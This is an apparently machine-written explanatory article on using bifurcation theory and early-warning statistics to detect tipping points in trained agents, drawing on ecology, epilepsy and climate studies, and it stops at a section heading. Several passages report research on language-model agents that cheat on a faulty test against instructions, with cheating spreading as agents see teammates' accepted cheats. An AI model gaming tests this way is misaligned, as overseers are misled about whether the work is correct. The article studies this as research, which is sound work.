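# Detecting tipping points in the behavior of trained agents

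## What a tipping point is and what warning it can give

A tipping point is a value of some condition at which a small further change makes a system behave very differently. Most research on tipping points concerns lakes, fisheries, vegetation and climate. Its mathematical basis is bifurcation theory, the study of how the long-run states of a system appear, vanish or lose stability as conditions vary. Agents trained by machine learning also sometimes change their behavior abruptly. An agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions, and its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that determines its actions from its observations. Researchers have begun to ask whether bifurcation theory can locate the thresholds at which agents change, and whether the warning signs that ecologists look for before a collapse would appear early enough to be useful.

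In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave language-model agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Each agent could also open a file that listed its teammates' submissions. When the file held no accepted cheat, 9% of the agents running gpt-4.1 cheated. When it held one, 86% did, and three raised the share only to 94%. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stayed the same throughout. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

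### The basic terms

The control parameter is the condition that varies. In Vaid's experiment it is the number of accepted cheats in the file; elsewhere it may be the noise in a reward signal, the length of a task or the size of a network. The behavioral measure is the number that indicates which behavior the agent shows. In Vaid's experiment it is the share of agents that cheat. Physicists call this kind of measure an order parameter.

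Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, restate a formal definition that Lenton and colleagues proposed for the climate. A control parameter ρ has a tipping point at ρc if a small step δρ beyond ρc changes some feature F of the system, within an observation time T, by at least a set amount F̂:

|F(ρc + δρ | T) − F(ρc | T)| ≥ F̂ > 0

The observer chooses F̂ and T, so whether a change counts as tipping depends partly on how large a change the observer considers important and how long they are willing to wait for it. Vaid's jump fits the definition only loosely, because the file can only contain a whole number of cheats, and so the step from zero to one cannot be made small. The definition also does not specify the cause. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, point out that several different mathematical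 structures produce the same outward pattern.

A system returns to a stable state after a small disturbance, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. A stable state's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the system settles into that state. A system leaves an unstable state after even the slightest disturbance, as a marble balanced on a ridge rolls off when pushed. Unstable states often lie on the border between two basins. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of these states as the control parameter varies.

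Some systems have two stable states over a range of the control parameter, with an unstable one between them. If the parameter rises slowly, the system stays in its old state until that state disappears, then jumps to the new one. Lowering the parameter to the value where the system jumped does not restore the old behavior, because the new state is also stable there. The parameter has to fall further, to the point where the new state disappears. This difference between the two jump points is called hysteresis.

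Hysteresis and simple memory of what has happened are easy to confuse. In one experiment, Vaid added a line to the file saying that an audit had since withdrawn the acceptance. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, still far above the rate among agents that saw no cheat. But each of those agents started fresh and read a file that still contained the cheat. Vaid had not returned the control parameter to its old value, so the result does not establish hysteresis.

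The term "phase transition" causes some confusion. In physics, it means a sharp change defined in the limit of a very large system, but machine learning papers tend to use it for any abrupt change in a measured quantity. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026), for example, uses it for a boundary found in experiments on a finite grid of task conditions.

### The simplest case, worked through

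The simplest equation that has a tipping point of the classic kind is

dx/dt = m − x²

where x is the state of the system and m the control parameter. The state stands still where x² = m. For positive m there are two such places, +√m and −√m. Above +√m the term x² is larger than m, so x falls; between the two points x rises; below −√m it falls without limit. The state +√m is therefore stable, and its basin of attraction is everything above −√m, which is the unstable state. As m decreases the two move toward each other, and at m = 0 they merge. For negative m there is no resting place left and x runs away. This is the saddle-node bifurcation, also called a fold. The equation describes only the neighborhood of the merger. In a fuller model other terms would catch the system in a different stable state, and only then could there be hysteresis.

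How fast does the system return to +√m after a small push? Write x = √m + y, where y is the size of the disturbance, and put this into the equation:

dy/dt = m − (√m + y)² = −2√m·y − y²

When y is small, we can ignore y² because it is much smaller. This leaves dy/dt = −r·y, where r = 2√m is the recovery rate, so the disturbance shrinks as exp(−r·t). The recovery rate is 2 at m = 1 and 0.2 at m = 0.01, so the same disturbance takes ten times as long to fade at m = 0.01. When the recovery rate falls toward zero in this way, it is called critical slowing down.

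An experimenter who can push the system may measure r directly. Very often one can only watch, and then the system's own random fluctuations have to do the work. Add noise of strength s to the linearized equation:

dy = −r·y·dt + s·dW

Here dW stands for independent random increments. Between one measurement and the next, a time Δt later, the old deviation shrinks by the factor a = exp(−r·Δt) and fresh noise comes in:

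y(t + Δt) = a·y(t) + ε

The fresh noise ε has the variance (s²/2r)(1 − a²). Once the fluctuations have settled, their variance V has to be the same before and after the step, which gives V = a²V + (s²/2r)(1 − a²), and hence

variance = s²/(2r)

For the correlation between neighboring measurements, multiply the step equation by y(t) and average. The noise term drops out, because ε is independent of y(t), and aV is left. Dividing by V gives

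lag-1 autocorrelation = exp(−r·Δt)

When the pull back to the stable state weakens, the effect of each random push lasts longer. These effects add up, so the variance rises. Each measurement also resembles the previous one more closely, so the autocorrelation rises. The numbers below use Δt = 1.

| m | Stable state | Recovery rate r | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.25 s² |
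| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.5 s² |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.25 s² |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 2.5 s² |

The variance rises tenfold between the first row and the last. Statistics like this, whose change is meant to warn of a tipping point, are called early-warning indicators. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) brought the idea to a wide audience. The three signals it derives from critical slowing down are the two indicators and the recovery rate itself.

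The table also shows that much of the warning comes late. When m has fallen from 1 to 0.25, three quarters of the way to the threshold, the recovery rate has only halved. This is because the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of m, which is particular to the saddle-node. In a different example from Scheffer and colleagues, dx/dt = c(x − a)(x − b), two states collide and exchange stability, and the recovery rate falls linearly with the distance between them.

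How much the variance rises also depends on how the noise enters. Scheffer and colleagues assume kicks of a fixed size that arrive once per time step, which gives a variance of σ²/(1 − a²), where σ is the size of a kick. With the values of a from the table, this variance rises only about threefold between m = 1 and m = 0.01. The autocorrelation is the same in both versions.

One can try to estimate the tipping date from the same formulas. Since r = 2√m and r = −ln(autocorrelation)/Δt, the measured autocorrelation gives m, and if m falls steadily, one can extend the line to the time when it reaches zero. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, shows that this estimate is fragile because the relation between m and r holds exactly only near the bifurcation. A straight-line extrapolation from further away gives a date that is too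 early in a standard model with two stable states and too late in a simple model of sea ice.

### What the formulas assume

The derivation used four assumptions:

- the old state loses its local stability, so that r really goes to zero;
- the control parameter changes slowly compared with the system's recovery;
- the noise is small and its character stays the same;
- the measured quantity moves along the direction in which the system is weakening.

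Local loss of stability is common but far from universal. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) sorts cases from the ecological literature by whether they show a rapid shift, a bifurcation or critical slowing down, and finds examples of nearly every combination. In one model of a food chain, three species coexist in chaotic fluctuations until a small increase in environmental randomness drives the top predator extinct. This change is a bifurcation, but neither the variance nor the skewness of any population changes as it approaches. In a model of a harvested prey population, the variance falls before the collapse.

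Slow change matters because variance and autocorrelation describe a system that has settled. In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) repeat Thompson and Sieber's condition that the parameter must drift much more slowly than the slowest disturbance decays, and that this disturbance must decay much more slowly than all the others. They see no reason to assume that a given system meets this condition. It must fail close to a saddle-node, because the recovery rate goes to zero there and the drift rate does not.

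Slowing down also makes its own detection harder. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, show that a variance estimated from closely spaced measurements has a relative error of about √(2/(rT)), where r is the recovery rate and T is the length of the record. An error of 10% requires a record of 100 time units when r = 2 and 1,000 when r = 0.2. The parameter will have moved during so long a record. In a simulation with values fitted to ocean temperatures, the approach to the threshold took 110 years, and they estimated the variance over a 50-year window. The variance was a usable signal for only about 31 of those 110 years. Before that, the rise was too small to detect, and afterwards a random jump was likely to come before the window had filled.

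The variance also depends on the noise, since its formula contains s² as well as r. If the disturbances double in strength, the variance quadruples even though the system is no closer to a threshold, and an observer who watches only the variance will raise a false alarm. The formula for autocorrelation does not contain s, but it assumes that successive disturbances are independent. If the disturbances become more persistent, the fluctuations will too, and autocorrelation will rise. According to Lohmann, before trusting either indicator one has to check whether the noise has memory, whether it is steady, and whether it depends on the state of the system. This is a serious concern for agents in training, because the batch size, the learning rate and the data can all change during a run and change the noise with them.

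The noise must also be small enough that fluctuations stay well short of the unstable state. In the worked example with s = 0.1, the fluctuations at m = 1 have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the unstable state is 2 away. At m = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.16 and the distance is only 0.2. The fluctuations are then too large to justify dropping the y² term, and the system will probably leave its basin before m reaches zero.

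The last assumption is that the quantity being measured will show the warning. Lohmann illustrates this with a model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries heat northward, which tracks temperature and salinity differences between ocean regions. The variance of the flow's strength, which depends on temperature minus salinity, hardly rises until very close to the collapse, even though strength is the obvious quantity to watch. The variance of temperature plus salinity rises strongly, because the system loses stability in that direction. It also matters where the noise acts. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model of juvenile fish, adults and predators in which the indicators rose only when the noise acted on the juveniles, and then only in the numbers of juveniles. A policy network may have millions of weights or more, and nobody knows beforehand which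 combination of them to watch. Average reward, the usual choice, may well be the wrong quantity to measure.

Even where all four conditions seem to hold, the indicators have a mixed record on real data.

### Tipping by bifurcation, by noise and by speed

Ashwin and colleagues divide tipping into three kinds. In bifurcation-induced tipping, the control parameter slowly passes a point at which the old state vanishes or loses stability. The formulas above and the worked example cover only this kind.

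Noise-induced tipping needs no change in the parameter. A run of random pushes in the same direction carries the system over the border of its basin. For the saddle-node with weak noise, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give the mean waiting time as

(π/√m)·exp(8m^(3/2)/(3s²))

The exponential makes the expected wait extremely sensitive to m. With s = 0.1, the wait is about 10^15 time units at m = 0.25 and about 130 at m = 0.04, where the recovery rate is still 0.4 and the old state is still stable. Noise therefore tends to trigger the jump before the drifting parameter reaches the calculated threshold. The timing of any one jump is random, so no indicator can predict it, but one can estimate how the risk grows.

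When a system has several stable states, noise can also determine which one it enters. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that random variation early in a run could determine where a population of language-model agents settled, after which its behavior was nearly deterministic.

In rate-induced tipping the old state never vanishes. It moves, and the system fails to keep up. A small change to the worked example is enough to show it. Let the whole landscape slide sideways at speed v:

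dx/dt = m − (x − c)², with dc/dt = v

If the landscape is frozen at any moment, it has a stable state at c + √m, and the recovery rate there is always 2√m. In terms of the position relative to the moving landscape, y = x − c, the equation becomes dy/dt = (m − v) − y², which is the saddle-node equation with m − v in place of m. The system follows the moving state with a lag while v is less than m, but falls behind permanently when v exceeds m. With m = 1, the system can keep up at a speed of 0.9 but not at 1.1, although the frozen system is equally stable in both cases. Ashwin and colleagues analyze the mirror image of this equation and find the same critical speed. In training, the counterpart would be a schedule of tasks that changes faster than the policy can adapt.

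Fang and colleagues conclude that indicators based on critical slowing down fail for tipping by noise and by speed, because both break the linear approximation. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) is slightly more cautious, stating that the slowing may be weak or absent. The sliding example supports the more cautious wording. The system recovers toward its moving target at the rate 2√(m − v), which falls as the speed v rises. If v rises gradually, an observer could have enough time to detect this slowing, but a sudden increase leaves no time to do so.

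Noisy systems can show other warning signs. Near a saddle-node, the pull back toward the stable state is weaker on the side facing the basin's border, so fluctuations reach further on that side and their distribution becomes skewed. Strong noise can also push the system back and forth between two stable states before it settles in the new one, which Scheffer and colleagues call flickering. Flickering is a warning only if someone notices the first visits to the new state and can still act on them.

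Hastings and colleagues extend the list to seven kinds, and two of the additions matter for agents. In one, a single large shock can push a system out of its basin. In the other, a system can stay for a long time in a state that looks stable, then leave it without any parameter changing, because the state was never stable. Hastings and colleagues add that any real case is likely to mix several of the idealized kinds.

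### Steep changes and better competitors

A graph of behavior against a control parameter may rise very steeply without any bifurcation. One example is dx/dt = m − 0.1x − x³, which has exactly one resting state for every value of m, and that state is always stable. As m goes from −0.1 to 0.1, the resting state moves from about −0.39 to 0.39, with most of the change close to m = 0. On a coarse grid of parameter values, this would look like a jump.

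The indicators do not separate the two cases well. In the smooth example, the recovery rate drops from 0.56 at m = −0.1 to 0.1 at m = 0 and then rises again. As it drops, the variance rises more than fivefold under the same noise. In any equation of this form, where m is simply added, the steepness of the curve equals 1/r, so a steep response always comes with a slow recovery. Boettiger and colleagues discuss an ecological model by Kéfi and colleagues in which prey numbers respond smoothly to grazing. Variance and autocorrelation rise to a rounded maximum and then fall, whereas a true bifurcation would give a sharp peak, but before the peak the two can look identical. Scheffer and colleagues also note that the signals tend to arise before steep changes that involve no bifurcation. Such a warning is still useful for avoiding surprises, but less useful for judging whether the change can be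 undone.

The strongest test for a tipping point is to move the parameter forward and then back without resetting the system. A smooth response retraces its path, while a saddle-node with two stable branches shows hysteresis if the noise is weak enough and the sweep is slow enough.

An old state can also give way while it is still locally stable. Boettiger and colleagues describe landscapes in which each patch of ground can carry either of two kinds of vegetation and patches influence their neighbors. At a certain level of rainfall, called the Maxwell point, a local disturbance begins to spread, and the new vegetation displaces the old across the whole landscape. A single patch on its own would have stayed stable until the rainfall had changed much further. The old state still recovers from small pushes as quickly as before, so there is no critical slowing down to warn of the change. Similarly,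 a learning agent's strategy may remain better than all its close variants while a quite different strategy becomes more rewarding. The agent then switches when exploration or chance brings the second strategy within reach.

### Where to find the state in a trained agent

The formulas describe a state x that returns to equilibrium after a disturbance. It is fairly clear what x might be in a lake, but for trained agents it depends on which of three settings is being studied.

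While an agent is still learning, the state is the set of its weights, together with whatever the training algorithm carries over from one update to the next. Time is training time, and the random choice of data supplies the noise. One training run is one trajectory, and an observer can follow its variance and autocorrelation, or disturb the weights and watch them return. For some simple learners, the threshold can even be calculated. But a policy in training is usually still changing, which makes these methods harder to apply. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports runs that spend long periods on plateaus with inferior strategies and move between them fairly quickly. Such a plateau could be a stable state that noise or a bifurcation ends, or one of the long transients that Hastings and colleagues describe.

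*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studies language models rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. Training is stable with up to 128 problems but fails with 512 or more, and in extreme cases the model ends up giving the same answer to everything. In Ding's simplified mathematical model, a small common bias toward one answer grows while the problems are undecided, then shrinks once enough of them have settled on their own answers. With more problems, settling takes longer and the bias has more time to grow. Collapse depends on the total growth over that period. Ding states that this is growth along a moving path, not the instability of a resting state, so no recovery rate falls to zero at the critical number of problems.

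An agent can still tip after training, when its weights are fixed. The state is then whatever carries over from one step to the next as the agent runs: the condition of its environment, the internal memory of a recurrent network, or the text of a conversation. Vaid's agents had fixed weights. Those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a second problem with an empty file, and 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The weights were identical, so most of the difference lay in the conversation itself. One could insert a disturbance, such as a misleading message, and count the turns the agent takes to return to its earlier behavior.

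The remaining setting is a series of separately trained agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must get past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it in testing, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels, and doing this in only 2% of levels greatly reduced the error. In a similar maze experiment the change was more gradual, with agents still steering by location until the region where the reward could be was quite large.

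In a plot of such results, with the share of randomized levels on one axis and the error on the other, each point is a separately trained agent, so there is no single trajectory to monitor, even though the plot looks like a bifurcation diagram. The agent trained with 2% did not start from the agent trained with none, and disturbing one does not affect the other. The autocorrelation from one agent to the next therefore does not measure recovery, and hysteresis cannot appear unless somebody continues training a finished agent at a different share. Researchers can still train many agents at each value and see whether their results scatter more widely, or fall into two groups, near the threshold. They can also estimate a recovery rate within each training run. Any warning from the series as a whole comes some distance before the threshold in the control parameter, rather than some time before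 it, and someone has to train agents close to the threshold to obtain it.

### Four questions for each case

These distinctions lead to four questions that one can put to any report of an abrupt change in an agent.

1. What varies? The answer should name a control parameter and state whether it moved during a single run or differed between runs. It also matters how finely the experimenters sampled it, since a coarse grid makes a slope look like a cliff.
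2. What could relax after a disturbance? This may be the weights, the environment, a memory or a conversation. If nothing carries over from one measurement to the next, critical slowing down has no meaning.
3. Did the old behavior lose its stability, or did a better competitor displace it? Recovery rates near the threshold and a sweep in both directions are the best evidence. A sharp graph is compatible with either, and with a smooth change.
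4. What gave notice, and how early? The interval between a warning and the change it announces is the lead time. An indicator that moves together with the behavior has a lead time of zero, and one that somebody picked out after seeing the jump still has to prove itself on new runs, including runs in which nothing happens, because only those reveal the false alarms.

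## How the warning signs have performed in ecology, climate and medicine

The best evidence for critical slowing down comes from the laboratory, where researchers can set the control parameter, repeat the experiment many times and locate the threshold independently. Field and clinical researchers can rarely do all three, and their results have been much less consistent.

### Yeast populations near collapse

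Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, grew budding yeast on sucrose. Yeast cells break sucrose down outside the cell, so each cell lives partly on sugar its neighbors have released. As a result, the cells multiply about 40% faster at medium densities than at low ones. Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh medium. The control parameter was the dilution factor. At a factor of 750, they moved one part in 750, which acts like a high death rate.

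They first located the threshold directly, by starting cultures at many different densities under eight dilution factors. At a factor of 250, the cultures always settled at a stable density. Between 500 and 1,600, they settled only if they had started above a critical density, and otherwise died out. This critical density, the unstable state, moved toward the stable one as the dilution factor rose, until the two met in a saddle-node bifurcation. At higher factors, every culture collapsed.

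The researchers then followed at least 46 settled cultures at each dilution factor for five days. The autocorrelation time, which in theory equals one divided by the recovery rate, rose from less than two days to more than a week as the threshold approached. The standard deviation of the density more than doubled, and its ratio to the mean density rose more than fourfold, partly because the mean was falling. The fluctuations began to grow at a dilution factor of about 1,000, and the autocorrelation time rose markedly at factors above 1,200. Skewness showed no systematic change.

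In a separate test, the researchers exposed the cultures to salt for one day. Cultures at low dilution factors recovered, but those at higher factors went extinct, even though they still had a stable state to return to. The slowing therefore coincided with a loss of resilience well before the threshold.

Boettiger and colleagues count this work among the best demonstrations that the indicators can be reliable, given enough samples, replicates and controls. But each culture stayed at one dilution factor, so the experiment compared separate populations at fixed distances from the threshold and did not measure how much warning an observer of a single declining population would have had. In *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, Ghadami, Gourgou and Epureanu (2018) forecast a yeast population's collapse from its response to disturbances, measured away from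 the threshold. Jeff Gore, the senior researcher on the 2012 experiment, told MIT News that in the wild "it's very hard to prove that this is happening".

### Epileptic seizures

Epilepsy is a natural test for the indicators. Several mathematical models describe the onset of a seizure as a bifurcation, and seizures recur in the same patient with long stretches between them, so researchers can count false alarms as well as hits.

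*No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz, 2019) analyzed 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 28 patients, covering 1,647 brain sites and 105 seizures. The researchers computed variance and lag-1 autocorrelation in windows of about 20 seconds. For each site, they measured how well each indicator separated the four hours before seizures from the rest of the recording.

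To test against chance, they shuffled the intervals between each patient's seizures 19 times and repeated the analysis each time. A site passed only if the real seizure times gave a better separation than all 19 shuffled sets, which would happen by chance about once in 20 times. About 82 sites should therefore have passed by chance, but 235 passed for autocorrelation and 190 for variance. At most of these sites, however, the indicators were lower before seizures, the opposite of critical slowing down. After checks on where the electrodes lay, only two or three patients showed slowing, at 1–2% of their sites. Periods shorter than four hours gave similar results.

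Both indicators varied strongly over about 24 hours, probably with sleep and waking. They also rose and fell in much the same way at times far from any seizure. Each window held about 4,000 samples, so more data per window would not have solved this problem.

Maturana, Meisel and colleagues (2020), in *Critical slowing down as a biomarker for seizure susceptibility*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They analyzed 2,871 seizures from 14 patients, recorded by implanted devices over much longer periods. Autocorrelation and variance followed daily cycles in all patients, and also cycles of 3 to 30 days in some. Seizures tended to occur while the indicators were rising, although in four patients most occurred while they were falling. The researchers acknowledge that a daily cycle would exist without epilepsy.

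The two results are compatible. A warning based on an indicator that rises for about half of each cycle will be on about half the time. It can identify the riskier parts of a patient's week without predicting any particular seizure. Researchers still debate whether seizures begin through a critical transition, according to *Active probing to highlight approaching transitions to ictal states*.

### False signals

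In *Echoes Before Collapse*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) tested how well variance distinguishes an approaching threshold from a change in noise. They ran 300 simulations of each of six models under two conditions. In one, the control parameter moved toward a threshold. In the other, it stayed fixed while the noise grew stronger and then weaker. In most of the models, variance separated the two conditions no better than chance.

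Persistent noise is harder to deal with, because it affects the autocorrelation too. Suppose that the disturbances have a memory of their own, which fades at the rate b, while the system recovers at the rate r. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, derive both indicators for this case:

variance = s²/(2rb(r + b))

lag-1 autocorrelation = (r·exp(−bΔt) − b·exp(−rΔt))/(r − b)

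Swapping r and b does not change either formula. With Δt = 1 and both rates close to 1, the autocorrelation is about 0.74. If either rate alone falls to 0.2, the autocorrelation rises to 0.93 and the variance grows more than eightfold. An observer therefore cannot tell from the autocorrelation and variance alone whether the system is weakening or the disturbances are becoming more persistent.

Even steady noise without memory can produce a false signal. In some systems with two or more variables, a disturbance grows for a while before it fades. In *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, Chekroun and Lucarini (2026) gradually strengthened this temporary growth in a two-variable model while keeping every recovery rate constant. The variance rose about a thousandfold and the lag-1 autocorrelation reached 0.9997, a stronger warning than a real approach to a saddle-node produces. Measuring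 a combination of the variables that decays at a single rate removes the false alarm, but finding that combination requires a good model of the system.

### Missing and reversed signals

The indicators can also fall as the danger rises. If the bowl that represents the stable state narrows to half its width but keeps its depth, its sides become steeper, so the recovery rate quadruples and the variance drops to a quarter. Each fluctuation is as likely to reach the rim as before, because the rim is half as far away and the fluctuations are half as wide. But the fluctuations happen four times as fast, so the expected time until the system escapes falls to a quarter.

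*Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) describes this mechanism and simulates it in a population that is losing territory. Variance and autocorrelation both fell by more than half, yet all 5,000 simulated populations died out within 871 time units. Someone looking for critical slowing down would have concluded that the population was becoming more stable. Falling indicators are not a reliable alarm either, because a bowl that deepens as it narrows may be getting safer. If a bowl both narrows and flattens, the two effects on the indicators can cancel out. Wilkat and colleagues also use the phrase "critical speeding up" for the declines they found before seizures, but they did not test whether a narrowing basin caused those declines.

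Noise can tip a system without warning because the recovery rate does not measure the risk of escape. In Chekroun and Lucarini's formulas for a saddle-node, when the recovery rate has halved, the barrier that a random fluctuation has to overcome has fallen to an eighth of its original size. In a few of the patients Maturana and colleagues studied, autocorrelation dropped sharply at the start of a seizure with little sign of slowing beforehand, as one would expect if a random push had caused the seizure.

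The choice of measured quantity can delay a signal until it is too late to be useful. Most measurements mix the direction in which the system is weakening with others that remain stable. In the worked saddle-node example, suppose the weakening direction contributes 1 unit of variance at m = 1. That contribution grows as 1/√m, so it has risen by 50% at m = 0.44, a little over halfway to the threshold. If a stable direction adds a constant 20 units, the total has to go from 21 to 31.5 for the same 50% rise. This happens only at m = 0.008, after more than 99% of the distance, and by then noise will probably have tipped the system. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a clear signal does not mean that a system is far from a threshold.

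Chen, Sanchez and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse*, found a related problem in yeast. They grew a producer strain that breaks down sucrose with a parasite strain that only consumes the resulting sugar. As the dilution factor rose toward the threshold for collapse, the producers became more numerous because the parasites declined and competed with them less. The relative size of the fluctuations rose sharply in each strain, but neither strain on its own showed a significant rise in autocorrelation or return time. The slowing appeared when the researchers followed the two densities together.

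Disturbing a system directly can still miss the slowing if the disturbance acts on the wrong part of the system. In a laser just below threshold, the power at which it begins to emit light, a sudden change in the pump power disturbs only the stored energy, which always recovers at the same rate. Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, instead disturbed the losses inside the laser, which affects the light itself, and found the slowing that earlier attempts with the pump had missed. When they raised the pump power quickly, recovery was slowest only after the laser had passed the threshold, so the peak in recovery time could not have served as a warning.

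In a system with inertia, some warning signs appear in the position but not in the velocity. A heavy ball pushed at random in a bowl wanders further as the bowl flattens, but its typical speed depends only on friction and the strength of the pushes. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that as such a system approaches the threshold, the variance of the position grows without limit, while that of the velocity stays at s²/(2η), where s is the strength of the pushes and η is the friction. The autocorrelation of the velocity doesn't approach 1 either, so someone who recorded only rates of change would see no critical slowing down. When friction is strong, the autocorrelation of the position is close to 1 even far from the threshold and has little room to rise.

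### Forecasting from the variance alone

A rising variance has many possible causes, but near a bifurcation it should rise along a particular curve. In the worked example the variance is s²/(4√m), which grows ever faster as m approaches zero. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, turns this into a test called TIPMOC. It fits the measured variances with the formula

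variance = A·(u_c − u)^(−γ) + B

where u is the control parameter, u_c is the unknown threshold, and γ is 1/2 for a saddle-node and 1 for several other bifurcations. It also fits a straight line, and compares the two with a score that penalizes extra parameters. If the curve is clearly better at three successive values of u, the method issues a warning and gives u_c as its forecast.

Masuda ran 100 simulations of each system and computed each variance from 100 samples. The table shows some of the results. An estimate counts as close if its error is at most a tenth of the distance between the starting value of u and the threshold.

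| Simulated system | Runs with a warning | Close estimates among these |
|---|---|---|
| Two stable states, saddle-node | 100% | 70% |
| The same, with persistent noise and irregular steps in u | 99% | 32% |
| Harvested population, saddle-node | 99% | 91% |
| Consumer and resource, onset of oscillations | 100% | 21% |
| Growing noise, no threshold | 0% | – |
| Harvested population, no threshold | 0% | – |

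The fifth row is the most encouraging. The system there did not tip, but its variance rose more steadily than in any system that did, so a rule based on a steady rise would have raised a false alarm. Estimates of the threshold's location are much weaker, and warnings that came early tended to place it too close.

TIPMOC addresses only some of the criticisms. In the growing-noise test, the variance rose in a straight line, which is the alternative built into the method. Noise that grew at an accelerating rate would be a harder test. In Chekroun and Lucarini's model, the variance grows with the square of the parameter, and TIPMOC might well misclassify that upward curve as a sign of an approaching threshold. The method also cannot detect a signal that is absent from the measured quantity.

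Masuda did not apply the method to real data, because experimental evidence that variance follows such a curve near tipping points remains limited. The method also needs at least ten values of the control parameter to give a warning, and the yeast experiment had eight. TIPMOC is a good reason to keep using variance in simulations and in experiments that allow many measurements after the system settles, but it does not yet justify confidence in a forecast from a single field record.

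### Sampling error

An autocorrelation estimated from n measurements has a standard error of about

√((1 − a²)/n)

where a is the true lag-1 autocorrelation. *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic*, which applies the indicators to the approach of sleep, uses windows of 100 samples that cover five minutes. In the worked example, a rises from 0.14 to 0.37 as the system covers the first three quarters of the distance to the threshold. With 100 measurements at each point, the difference of 0.23 has a standard error of about 0.14, so chance could easily produce or hide it. About 140 measurements at each point would make the difference twice its standard error.

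Measuring more often does not reduce the error much. For closely spaced measurements, 1 − a² is approximately 2rΔt, and the relative error of the estimated recovery rate is √(2/(rT)), which does not depend on the spacing Δt and is the same limit as for the variance. Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring resilience in bursts*, show that brief, intense bursts of measurement can often replace continuous monitoring, but each burst must still be long compared with the recovery time.

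Replicates are a better remedy. Five days of data from one yeast culture contain only four pairs of successive days. With an autocorrelation time of two days, a is about 0.61, and an estimate from four pairs would have a standard error of about 0.4. The 46 cultures together supply 184 pairs, which reduces the error to about 0.06. Field ecologists usually have one lake or fishery, and Hastings and colleagues note that many warning methods need longer and better records than ecological monitoring provides.

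### Selection bias and base rates

Researchers often test indicators on records chosen because a collapse occurred. This biases the test in the indicators' favor, even if the system was not losing stability before it collapsed. Noise usually has to push a stable system several times in the same direction to tip it. Such a run of pushes makes successive measurements more alike and carries them far from the mean, so autocorrelation and variance can rise near the end of the record. Similar runs in the same system also end in recovery, but records chosen for their collapses exclude them. Wilkat and colleagues suggest that selective use of data may have contributed to the earlier disagreement about seizures.

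Climate research is especially prone to this problem because abrupt changes are rare and each one happened under different conditions. Researchers have used slowing to argue that the Greenland ice sheet and the Atlantic overturning circulation are approaching thresholds. Neither has tipped, so nobody can yet judge whether those warnings are right. Past changes have known outcomes, but scientists tend to choose which ones to study because of those outcomes. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize flickering and applied it to an Ethiopian lake-basin record that covers the end of a humid period in Africa, and to four body-temperature records of dormice around hibernation. The network gave a warning for the Ethiopian record and two of the dormouse records. All five records contained a transition, so they cannot provide a false-alarm rate. The paper describes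 the results for the other two dormice as missed detections in one place and as evidence that the method avoids false positives in another.

Selection bias matters because the share of collapses that had a warning is different from the share of warnings that precede a collapse. Suppose that 5% of systems tip, and that a detector catches 80% of these and raises a false alarm in 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 systems:

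| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Does not tip | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 warnings are correct. A warning still raises the probability of tipping from 5% to about 30%, and the absence of a warning lowers it to about 1%. If half of the systems tipped, 89% of the same detector's warnings would be correct, so a trial with equal numbers of tipping and stable systems makes the warnings look far more reliable than they are in practice. When tipping is rare, reducing false alarms increases the share of correct warnings more than improving detection does. Catching every collapse would raise that share only to 34%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 81%.

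These figures assume one test per system. Monitoring requires repeated tests, and ten independent tests of a stable system, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, have a 65% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

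## Simple learning agents whose thresholds can be calculated

For a few very simple learners, one can write equations for how behavior changes during training and solve them for the threshold at which a stable behavior disappears. The recovery rate and the hysteresis can also be calculated with algebra. These learners are the most favorable case for bifurcation analysis of agents. Simulations published in 2026 show how much of the analysis still holds when real learning algorithms replace the equations.

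### Q-learning with random exploration

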